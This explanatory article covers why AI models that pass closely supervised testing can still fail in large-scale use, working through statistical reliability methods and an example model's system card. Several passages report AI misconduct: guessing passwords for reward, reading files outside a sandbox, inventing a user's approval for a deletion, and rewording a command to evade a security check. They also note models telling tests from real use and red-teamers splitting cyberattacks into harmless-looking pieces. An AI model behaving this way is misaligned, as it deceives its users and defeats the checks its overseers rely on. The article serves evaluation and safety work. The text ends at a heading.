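# Why AI systems that pass closely supervised testing can fail in large-scale use

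## How checking changes when an AI system is released

An AI company checks a new system both before and after release, but after release there are far more outputs to check. Before release, employees, hired testers and graders (people or models that label outputs as acceptable or not) work through thousands or tens of thousands of outputs. After release, a popular system can produce that many in a few seconds, and people read almost none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of language models in use at billions of queries a day (one billion a day is about 11,600 a second).

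OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In late September, the company announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each of them sent only one message a week, ChatGPT would receive about 170 million messages a day.

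A good test result is evidence about how a system will behave in large-scale use, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The distinction between failures and faults, which people often confuse, helps show how much weaker. A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, while a *fault* is the underlying defect that produces failures on some inputs. If an AI agent guesses a password it has no permission to use, the guess is a failure, and the fault is whatever training left in the model that makes it guess. Blocking the guess deals with that one failure but doesn't remove the fault. An engineer can often find the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a language model's fault lies somewhere in billions of numerical weights, and developers mostly infer it from the failures they happen to see.

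### One model, from training to wide use

Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model from Anthropic, is a convenient example because its *System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model on 1 September, describes the checks in some detail. Anthropic also offers the model to vetted customers, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, so a test of the model without safeguards, under either name, is relevant to both.

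Checking starts during training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever earned a high score. While Fable 5.1 was being trained, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sampled its attempts at every training step and looked for cheating. In a large family of coding tasks, it found cheating that earned a reward in about 0.06% of attempts. People found a problem that the automatic checks had not been catching well. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic built a separate test for this, and the model guessed credentials in every run. The staff audited all the computer-use tasks, concluded that around half either rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and withdrew those tasks from later training runs. This helps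 later models, but Fable 5.1 was released with the habit of guessing credentials.

The next checks are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. One Anthropic benchmark covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The bare model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where standing instructions (a "system prompt") accompany every conversation. In longer tests, a second model plays the user, following a brief that experts wrote. When these conversations were about suicide and self-harm, the bare model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of them (±14 points). Experts who read the transcripts noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way of getting relief, even while discouraging it. Before launch, Anthropic added a passage against this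 to the claude.ai instructions, and the score was 94% with a near-final version of them. Developers who build on the bare model don't get that fix automatically, but Anthropic encourages them to write their own.

Even before a model of Fable 5.1's size is released, other models review most of the test transcripts and people read only a sample. In Anthropic's roughly 4,100 automated audit sessions, an investigator model probed Fable 5.1 in simulated situations drawn from some 2,100 mostly handwritten descriptions, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen traits. Across the whole assessment of the model's conduct, the company generated tens of thousands of transcripts, of which experts read hundreds.

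Testers also deliberately try to provoke failures, which is known as red-teaming. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1, and reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was permitted defensive work, while in the other ten the testers had split the job into pieces that each looked innocent. A second contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Testers at this stage naturally read responses closely because they are hoping to find a failure.

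Even so, testers still miss some incidents. In one of thousands of trials at another outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it). The partner searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test, apparently without anyone noticing at the time. The partner fixed the vulnerability. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and some other recent incidents.

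Before general release, Anthropic's staff also used the model for real work in a limited trial. An automated pipeline later reviewed the model's responses and flagged fewer than 0.01% of them for working around restrictions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another, a malfunctioning security check was blocking routine commands, so the model reworded a command to keep the check from recognising it. Auto mode, another safeguard that can refuse an action before it runs, blocked the reworded command.

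After release, software does nearly all of the checking. Classifiers inspect requests as they arrive and can block them or pass them to a less capable model, and slower offline monitoring looks for patterns later. To learn how its filters treated real cybersecurity work, Anthropic sampled live traffic and had a language model grade it, using a privacy-preserving aggregation method so that no employee needs to read the conversations. Developers can respond to a failure found at this stage by tightening a filter or adding a line to the system prompt, but a fault in the weights generally has to wait for more training. In this case a new model came quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the system card.

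### Putting numbers on it

Four quantities describe most of what changes along the way.

The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability of failure per use. A "use" can be a message, a conversation, a task or an hour, and the choice can change the rate substantially. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that one run of an AI agent can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. If we treat Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% of completions as a failure rate, so that each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of failing, a task that took 200 completions would have a chance of at least one failure of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

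*Exposure*, written n, is the number of uses over which failures can occur. The expected number of failures is n × p.

*Oversight density* (d) is the share of outputs that a person or program examines, multiplied by the chance that the examiner recognises a failure. The term is a working measure for this reference, not an established one. It combines the two factors because the developer misses a failure whether nobody examines it or the examiner doesn't recognise it. If a system produces n outputs and each has probability p of being a failure, the expected number of failures noticed is n × p × d. This formula assumes that examiners choose outputs without regard to whether they are failures. A monitor that selects suspicious outputs will notice more failures than the formula gives, sometimes many more.

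The *correction rate*, written c, is the share of failures that someone or something stops or repairs before they do harm. The expected number of failures not corrected in time is n × p × (1 − c). Noticing and correcting can each happen without the other. A filter can block a bad action that no person ever hears about, and a reviewer can find a failure a week too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the same distinction, listing "asynchronous monitoring" of internal use separately from "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes and code review.

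One of the Fable 5.1 tests gives a rough idea of the correction rate, c. Anthropic planted malicious instructions in 110 web environments and made ten attempts in each. With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. With auto mode on, none did. The correction rate was close to 1 for these attacks, but Anthropic already had them in its collection.

Suppose an AI system fails on 1 in 10,000 outputs, both in testing and after release. The developer tests it on 5,000 outputs and has people read every one, and they recognise 90% of the failures. After release, the system produces 10 million outputs a day. Reviewers read 0.1% of these and recognise 60% of the failures in the ones they read.

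| | Development test | One day of use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (n) | 5,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share read | 100% | 0.1% |
| Failures recognised when read | 90% | 60% |
| Oversight density (d) | 0.9 | 0.0006 |
| Expected failures (n × p) | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures noticed (n × p × d) | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The system is equally reliable on both sides of the table. It produces an average of half a failure per test in development, so about six tests in ten would contain no failures, but it produces a thousand failures a day in use.

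The bottom row shows that a team counting only the failures it notices would see about half a failure in the test and about half a failure a day after release, and could easily conclude that little had changed. The reviewers read 10,000 outputs a day, twice the whole development test, and recognise a failure about once every 40 hours. Roughly 1,700 failures occur for each one they notice. Reading every output at a minute each would take around 21,000 people working eight-hour days, which is why companies use software instead. An automatic monitor that examined every output and recognised 30% of failures would raise d from 0.0006 to 0.3, provided that rate also held for failures nobody had thought of when building it.

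### Why a good result can mislead

Too few trials alone can explain the example. Jones and colleagues also isolate this cause, noting that even if test queries and real queries come from the same source, the real ones outnumber the test ones by orders of magnitude, so something that never happened in the test can be routine in use. Reliability engineers worked out long ago how tightly a test without failures limits p. More testing helps up to a point, but Anthropic describes some behaviours as so rare that no feasible number of audit sessions could characterise them, and regards this as a permanent limit of testing by observation.

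Even a large test can mislead if its inputs differ from what users send. The table held p at 1 in 10,000 on both sides, which was generous because p depends on what people ask. A test can therefore overstate or understate p in ordinary use. Fable 5.1's bare-model failure rate of about 5% on harmful requests is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because Anthropic chose those requests for being harmful and most users never send anything like them. Anthropic also concedes that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, so a low misbehaviour score in that audit is weak evidence about both.

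Less correction affects c, and it can make the same number of failures do much more harm. In a test, hardly anything depends on the answer. If the model gives a wrong dose, a grader reads it and nobody takes the drug. In the pilot, auto mode caught the reworded command before it ran. If a customer runs an agent without that safeguard, and has stopped reading each step because the last few hundred were fine, a failure is much less likely to be caught before it does harm. A test that measures only how often the model fails would give the same result for the pilot and for this customer.

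The remaining reason is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test, the model labelled conventional test sets as tests almost every time, and real traffic as tests only 5.4% of the time. A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. But if it does, its failure rate in tests will differ from its failure rate in use, and adding more questions it recognises as tests will only make the estimate of the test rate more precise.

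## What a test without failures says about later use

A model can get through a small test without a single failure and still fail thousands of times after release. This can happen even if the test inputs are a random sample of what users will send, the graders catch every failure, and the model behaves as it does in real use.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n uses all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derived this formula at NASA for software such as flight controls, which handles a new input many times a second. For small p, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − exp(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected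 number of failures.

If a failure happens on average once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing it, because the expected number of failures, np, is 0.01. In 10 million uses, np is 10, and the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99%.

A developer doesn't know p, but can calculate how large it could be before m trials without a failure would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is found by solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/m (3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20). Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its use in medicine to 1975.

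A run of 3,000 trials without a failure is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would produce about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The system may be far better than that, and may never fail at all, but the test results can't show which is true. To lower the upper limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

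As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate p were above the bound, a clean test would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability would depend on what one believed about p before the test.

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, while showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives about 4,600 trials without a failure for 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

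Missed failures raise the upper bound further. In the earlier example, where people recognised 90% of failures in 5,000 outputs, finding no failures would give only as much evidence as 4,500 trials in which every failure was recognised. The upper bound would then be about 6,700 failures a day, although the true figure was 1,000.

### Testing for very rare failures

Civil aviation has long asked for catastrophic failure rates below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. This limit is reasonable given how many hours a fleet flies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this rate would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

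Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Running several copies at once divides the testing time by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years |
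| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because they are based on stopping the test at the first failure, which gives a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the 3/m rule, a test without failures would have to run three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli thought that developers of such systems could rarely afford more than ten copies. An AI company can easily run 10,000 conversations at once. If each took a minute, the company could produce 3 billion in about seven months. If none of them contained a failure, that would be enough to support an upper bound of one failure in a billion conversations. Rates this low matter for AI because Jones and colleagues assume traffic of a billion queries a day, at which one failure in a billion queries means one failure a day on average.

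But someone or something has to judge all those outputs. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible since their original paper, and that the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the software engineer's term for a grader. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, testing 3 billion conversations instead of 3,000 will not reveal it.

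### The chance that the next stretch is clean

A developer may care less about p than about whether the next month will pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this question in their 1993 paper with Bayesian statistics, which starts from beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them on evidence.

They assume that the system fails at a constant rate λ, so that it survives a time t with probability exp(−λt), and that the test represents real use. They also assume an observer who starts out ignorant, which they model with a "flat" prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀ × exp(−λt₀). Averaging exp(−λt) over that density gives the probability R of no failure in the next t hours:

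R = t₀ / (t + t₀)

Counting uses instead of hours makes almost no difference. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 will also have none is one half, and the chance for the next million is about 1%. The chance is 90% or higher only if the later period of use is at most a ninth as long as the test.

The flat prior is the weakest part of this, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". If we count in uses, it means believing, before any testing, that there is a 90% chance the system fails in more than one use in ten. Few developers believe that about a system they are about to release. A more natural way to represent ignorance would treat each order of magnitude of the failure rate as equally likely, but that prior gives no usable prediction when there are no failures. Littlewood and Strigini reply that one can quibble about how to represent ignorance,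 but no way of representing it will close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the test and the claim.

### What a strong prior belief adds

An observer who isn't ignorant can do better. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, two numbers, a and b, describe the prior belief, roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours:

R = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Their example is a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The developer tests it for 1,000 hours and nothing goes wrong. One prior that would let the developer conclude that the system meets the requirement has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. But this prior already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raises that chance by only about four percentage points.

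Something other than the test therefore has to justify the belief, and the obvious candidate is a track record. If a development method has met the requirement all n times it was used, and we start out knowing nothing about how often it works, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five models all met some standard would have a one in seven chance of missing it with the sixth. That also assumes the sixth is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

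Mathematical proof can support strong beliefs about small programs, but it needs a formal description of what the program should do, and nobody has one for a harmless answer. Gradual improvement can also help if each change is small and the product then runs long enough to build a track record. But retraining a language model can have unintended effects on its behaviour, so retraining is hard to count as a small change.

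A developer might instead think the system may have no fault of a certain kind. This can greatly raise the estimated chance of later use without failures, but how much depends on the failure rates the developer considers possible if there is a fault. Suppose the developer gives a 50% chance to there being no such fault, and then sees 10,000 uses without a failure. If the other 50% is spread evenly over all possible failure rates, the chance that the next million uses are also clean is 99.99%, since nearly every faulty system would have failed during the test. If the other 50% is all on a failure rate of 1 in 200,000, the chance is 52%, because a system with that rate would probably pass the test and then almost certainly fail during the next million uses.

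In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and then uses the compatible prior least favourable to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high prior confidence could still bring the failure-free distance required of a self-driving car down to a feasible length. For AI models, a 50% belief that a model will never give harmful advice seems indefensible, because harmful advice is such a broad category. The same degree of belief is much easier to defend for an action that the surrounding software blocks, such as sending an email from a machine with no network connection.

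### When failures cluster

So far every trial has counted as separate evidence, but in practice failures often come in groups. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list some reasons: similar inputs can arrive one after another, conditions can get steadily harder, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. This last problem could easily affect an AI agent that writes a false assumption into its notes.

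A test can be much weaker when many of its conversations come from the same users. Suppose 100 testers had 30 conversations each, and all 3,000 were clean. If a failure depends on something about the user, such as an unusual language or software setup, and affects either all of a person's conversations or none, the test contains only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% of users instead of 0.1% of conversations. Among 10 million users, the system could fail every time for up to 300,000 people.

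Topics can have a similar effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores (the usual measure of their uncertainty) 3.05 times as large. Since that error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

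If rare failures clustered to the same degree, the 3/m bound would be about nine times looser. A test without failures can't show whether they do. Miller's method measures how failures group together, so it gives an uncertainty of zero when there are none. The developer has to use an estimate from earlier tests that did contain failures, or count users or topics instead of conversations, which gives a much weaker bound.

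*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a simple model in which one failure changes the chance that the next trial fails. If the chance of failure right after a failure is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and by the paper's formula 3,000 clean trials allow a failure rate as high as about 1 in 100. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the one before, so a test is all failures or all successes. A system with a failure rate slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

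For a given p, clustering leaves the expected number of failures at np. It concentrates those failures, so fewer users encounter any and those who do encounter more. Stretches without a failure also become more common, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ overstates the chance of seeing at least one failure, both in testing and in use.

Salako and Zhao found that even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can eventually undo the benefit of more testing. They considered an assessor who sees a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000 rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures starts to look like evidence that the tests are too easy, or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is missing failures. In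 some scenarios in their companion paper, the assessor is more confident in a system with a few failures than in one with none.

This is a worst case, because they chose the least favourable prior for each length of test. They also report preliminary results in which some initial belief that the system is faultless keeps confidence much closer to the ordinary calculation. If a test seems to be going too well, it makes sense to check the grader rather than stop testing. One way is to add known failures to the test and see if the grader flags them.

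### When the model changes

Test evidence applies only to the version tested. Littlewood advises treating a program as new after a fix and counting only the failure-free use since then, because the fix may have added a worse fault than the one it removed. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a history of fixes, can't rule this out for the latest fix. If 3,000 failure-free trials are spread evenly over three versions of a model, the current version has only 1,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000.

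Some evidence can still be used after a system changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for doing this with self-driving cars, if the assessor can support the assumption that the new version is an improvement. With a retrained model, that assumption is often in question.

Repeated attempts make a clean result weaker evidence. A version whose failure rate is exactly 3/m has about a 5% chance of completing m trials without a failure. If the developer changes something after each failed test but the changes don't lower the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts is about 40%. The developer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the clean one.

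Most AI tests do turn up failures, and developers then fix or plan for the kinds they have seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Their bound on this probability stays valid however often the developer looks at the results before deciding to stop testing.

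One study estimated the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, using about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. The chance started at around 15% and fell slowly. On average, 3,045 labelled sessions were needed to establish with 95% confidence that it was below 10%. A test of about that length with no failures would have put the total failure rate below 0.1%, but these agents kept failing in new ways. Using a cheap, imperfect grader and checking only some of its labels reduced the trusted labels needed to 896, but increased the sessions needed to 8,943.

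The method counts a trivial new failure and a disastrous one equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

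## Testing in proportion to expected use

The arithmetic of failure-free testing only works if the test inputs resemble a random sample of what users will send. Software engineers have a standard way to produce such inputs, which comes mainly from John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories. Its central tool is the *operational profile*, a list of the kinds of use a system will meet and the probability of each. Musa (1996) explained in *The Operational Profile* that he and his colleagues developed it to make tests and the resulting reliability figures as realistic as possible.

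### Musa's procedure

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) starts by defining what counts as a failure, which can include a correct answer that arrives too late. It then sorts failures into severity classes, because some matter far more than others. A table by Musa, reproduced in course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives a target failure rate for each level of harm. The target is one failure an hour if a failure costs $1, one in 1,000 hours if it costs $1,000, and one in a billion hours if it kills hundreds of people or costs over $1 billion. The expected loss (cost times frequency) is about a dollar an hour at every level.

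Next, the engineers list the system's operations, meaning the distinct jobs it does, and work out how often each occurs. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) lists 11 operations for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax calls make up 15% of use, adding a subscriber makes up 0.05%, and recovering from a hardware failure happens once in a million operations. According to *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on Musa's courses, a typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations and takes about half an hour of staff time per operation. Engineers get the frequencies from an earlier version's logs or from business records, and estimate them if neither is available.

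The testers then draw test cases in these proportions, so 15% of the Fone Follower tests are fax calls. In a test of 500 cases, hardware recovery would get only 0.0005 of a case in strict proportion. Williams multiplies that share by 4,000, because the target failure rate for this critical operation is 4,000 times lower than the target for the whole system. Hardware recovery then gets two cases, enough to check whether it works at all but far too few to estimate how often it fails.

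During the test, engineers record failures against *execution time*, the time the processor has spent running the program. Musa and Ackerman prefer this to calendar time because a program can fail only while it is running. Williams also allows "natural units" such as telephone calls or queries.

If engineers fix faults as they go, the failure rate falls during the test, so the average over the whole test overstates the final rate. Musa and Ackerman therefore fit a curve to the failures. One of their curves assumes that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average. After an execution time τ, the rate is then

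λ(τ) = λ₀ × exp(−λ₀τ / ν₀)

where λ₀ is the rate at the start and ν₀ is the number of failures that would occur if testing and fixing went on forever. In their example, 98 failures occur in about 11 hours of processor time. The fitted curve puts the failure rate in use at about 13 an hour for the software as it was when testing began and 0.85 an hour by the end, with 95% confidence that it is now no higher than 1.47.

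The engineers keep testing until they have enough confidence that the rate has reached the target. Musa's later rule is to wait until the estimated rate is half the target, which leaves room for error, and to fix the causes of any severe failures before release. (For software from an outside supplier, a sequential acceptance chart does the same job.)

### Testing compression

The engineers in that example saw twice as many failures per hour in the test as they expected in use, because they had left out repeated cases. If a telephone exchange has connected a hundred ordinary local calls correctly, another hundred will probably reveal nothing new, so testers drop most of them and try something else. Musa and Ackerman call this *testing compression*. A compression factor converts one rate to the other:

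failure rate in use = failure rate in the test ÷ compression factor

Suppose 10,000 real conversations contain 20 failures, and half of the conversations repeat requests that the system has already handled correctly. Dropping the repeats leaves 20 failures in 5,000 conversations, so the failure rate in the test is 0.4%. Dividing that by the compression factor of 2 gives the failure rate in use, 0.2%.

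This works only if every dropped case would have passed. That is often a reasonable assumption for an ordinary program, because the same input in the same state usually gives the same result. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time. If it fails on one in 500 attempts at a very common request, testers who try the request once and drop the repeats will probably miss the failure. They will also divide by a factor that is too large, so they will predict too few failures in use. A developer could check the factor by comparing an earlier version's failure rates on the compressed test and on an uncompressed sample.

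### An example with three kinds of use

A single factor is also not enough when the test changes the mix of uses. For example, people may use an AI assistant for everyday requests, specialised work and a few high-stakes decisions, and it may fail at a different rate on each.

| Kind of use | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of failures in use | Share of failures in a test with equal numbers |
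|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0090% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Specialised | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.0495% | 78% | 9% |
| High-stakes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0050% | 8% | 91% |
| All | 100% | | 0.0635% | 100% | 100% |

The failure rate in use is 0.0635%, or 6,350 failures in 10 million uses. A test suite with equal numbers from each class would have a failure rate of 1.84%, the plain average of the three rates. That is about 29 times the rate in use, and would lead the developer to expect 184,000 failures.

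Besides overestimating the failure rate, the same suite can hide a decline in reliability. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate on high-stakes requests but multiplies the rate on everyday ones by ten. The failure rate on the suite drops from 1.84% to 1.03%, while the rate in use more than doubles, to 0.142%.

A developer who keeps the results for each class separate can correct the bias by weighting them by the profile, but weighting can't make up for a lack of tests. With 1,000 tests in each class, the everyday class would probably show no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. Everyday requests alone could then contribute up to 0.27 percentage points to the overall failure rate, over four times the true total.

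If all 3,000 tests were drawn in proportion to use, only about three would be high-stakes, and there would be about an 86% chance that all three passed. It makes more sense to give the high-stakes class more tests than its share and then weight the results by expected use.

Differences in severity are another reason to report separate failure rates. The high-stakes class causes 8% of the failures, but if each of those does 100 times as much harm as any other failure, the class causes about 90% of the harm. The overall rate of 0.0635% doesn't show this, which is why Musa and Ackerman want a rate for each severity class.

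### Tests designed to cause failures

Weighting by expected use can't correct the results of adversarial suites, the sets of inputs used in red-teaming. Nobody knows how often a user will split a cyberattack into innocent-looking pieces, as the red-teamers did with Fable 5.1. A success rate of 5% on such a suite also depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so the same model will do worse against better testers.

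These suites are still very good at finding faults. In the three-class example, 1,000 high-stakes tests would produce about 50 failures, while 1,000 tests in proportion to use would produce fewer than one on average. But to make the system more reliable, a developer also has to consider how often users would have encountered each fault. Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini therefore compare operational testing with "debug testing", which seeks out failures. They judge each method by how reliable the software is after the developer has removed the cause of every failure found, whereas earlier comparisons had used the probability of finding a failure. Finding and removing one fault that users encounter every day can improve reliability more than doing so for ten they never encounter.

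Musa (1993) also recommended the profile for this purpose, arguing in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have had the most testing, and the software will be as reliable as is practically achievable in the time. Williams illustrates the idea with two operations that make up 90% and 10% of use. Each has ten faults, and engineers have ten hours to find and fix them at a rate of one per hour. If they split the time equally, five faults remain in each operation. If they spend nine hours on the common operation and one on the other, one fault remains in the common operation and nine in the other, so the average weighted by use falls from 5 to 1.8.

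But spending all ten hours on the common operation would lower it to 1.0, so testing in proportion to use isn't the best choice even here. *A Statistical Analysis of Operational Profile Driven Testing* notes that nobody had proved or refuted the general claim, and finds that profile-driven testing helps until the software is very reliable, when over-testing removes the benefit. An AI developer whose model rarely fails on common requests may therefore do better to look for faults in unusual ones, but would still need a profile to estimate the failure rate in use.

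Some malicious users of AI systems look for inputs that get past the safeguards and share what they find, whereas a telephone subscriber doesn't look for the one call in a million that will break the exchange. An attack that was practically absent from last month's traffic can become common, so a developer has good reason to guard against it whatever its share in the profile.

### HIP-LLM, a version for language models

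*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the operational profile to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, if the tasks follow a stated profile.

The assessor first divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so results in law don't affect the estimate for coding. Within a domain, results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others. If the model does well in Python and there are only a few C++ tests, the Python results raise the estimate for C++. With more C++ tests, the C++ results count for more.

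The method is Bayesian, so the assessor also has to supply a prior belief about each domain. Choosing a single prior is hard to justify, and HIP-LLM accepts ranges instead. In one example, the assessor thinks that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from 30 to 100 earlier observations. The program translates the belief into ranges for four parameters and repeats the calculation for many combinations of them. (The ranges in the example are looser than the belief, since some combinations imply an average success rate of only 67%.)

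The profile comes in when HIP-LLM combines the results. If θ is the success rate in a subdomain, Ω is that subdomain's share of its domain and W is the domain's share of all use, the overall success rate is

p = Σ W × (Σ Ω × θ)

Here p is the probability that a task succeeds, although elsewhere it is the probability of failure. The chance that the next n tasks all succeed is pⁿ. Each prior gives a somewhat different answer, so the result is a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lower end of that range for cautious decisions.

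They tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no data on real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its size. Reading made up 85.1% of the profile and coding 14.9% only because the reading benchmarks were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's unweighted average over the four benchmarks was 67%, but its weighted average was about 81%. At an 81% success rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 12%.

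Another experiment changed only the profile. GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55% on RACE-H, which uses high-school reading exams. Based on these scores, GPT-4o's failure rate rises from about 13% to 41% as the share of RACE-H rises from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate rises only from about 11% to 15%. The size of GPT-4o's change is uncertain because the paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, which doesn't fit a score of 55%. Whatever the correct score is, a profile matters most for a model that is much better at some tasks than at others.

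The researchers checked the estimates on simulated data, for which they knew the true success rate was 58.6%. The test had 1,900 tasks. HIP-LLM's central estimates were off by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when weighted by dataset size, and by 0.4 to 1.2 points when weighted by the true profile. A much simpler Bayesian method, which treats each subdomain separately, also did better with the true profile, with its error falling from 1.3 points to 0.8. So the right weights seem to have helped more than the more elaborate statistics did. But the differences are small compared with HIP-LLM's 90% intervals, which were at least four points wide. The simulated system also failed on 41% of tasks, which makes it a poor model for rare failures.

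The definition of failure affected the results too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47.1% of 257 programming tasks when only its first attempt counted, and 49.4% when one success in three attempts was enough. HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against applying it to agents, whose tasks often depend on what they did before.

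### Looking for failures without biasing the estimate

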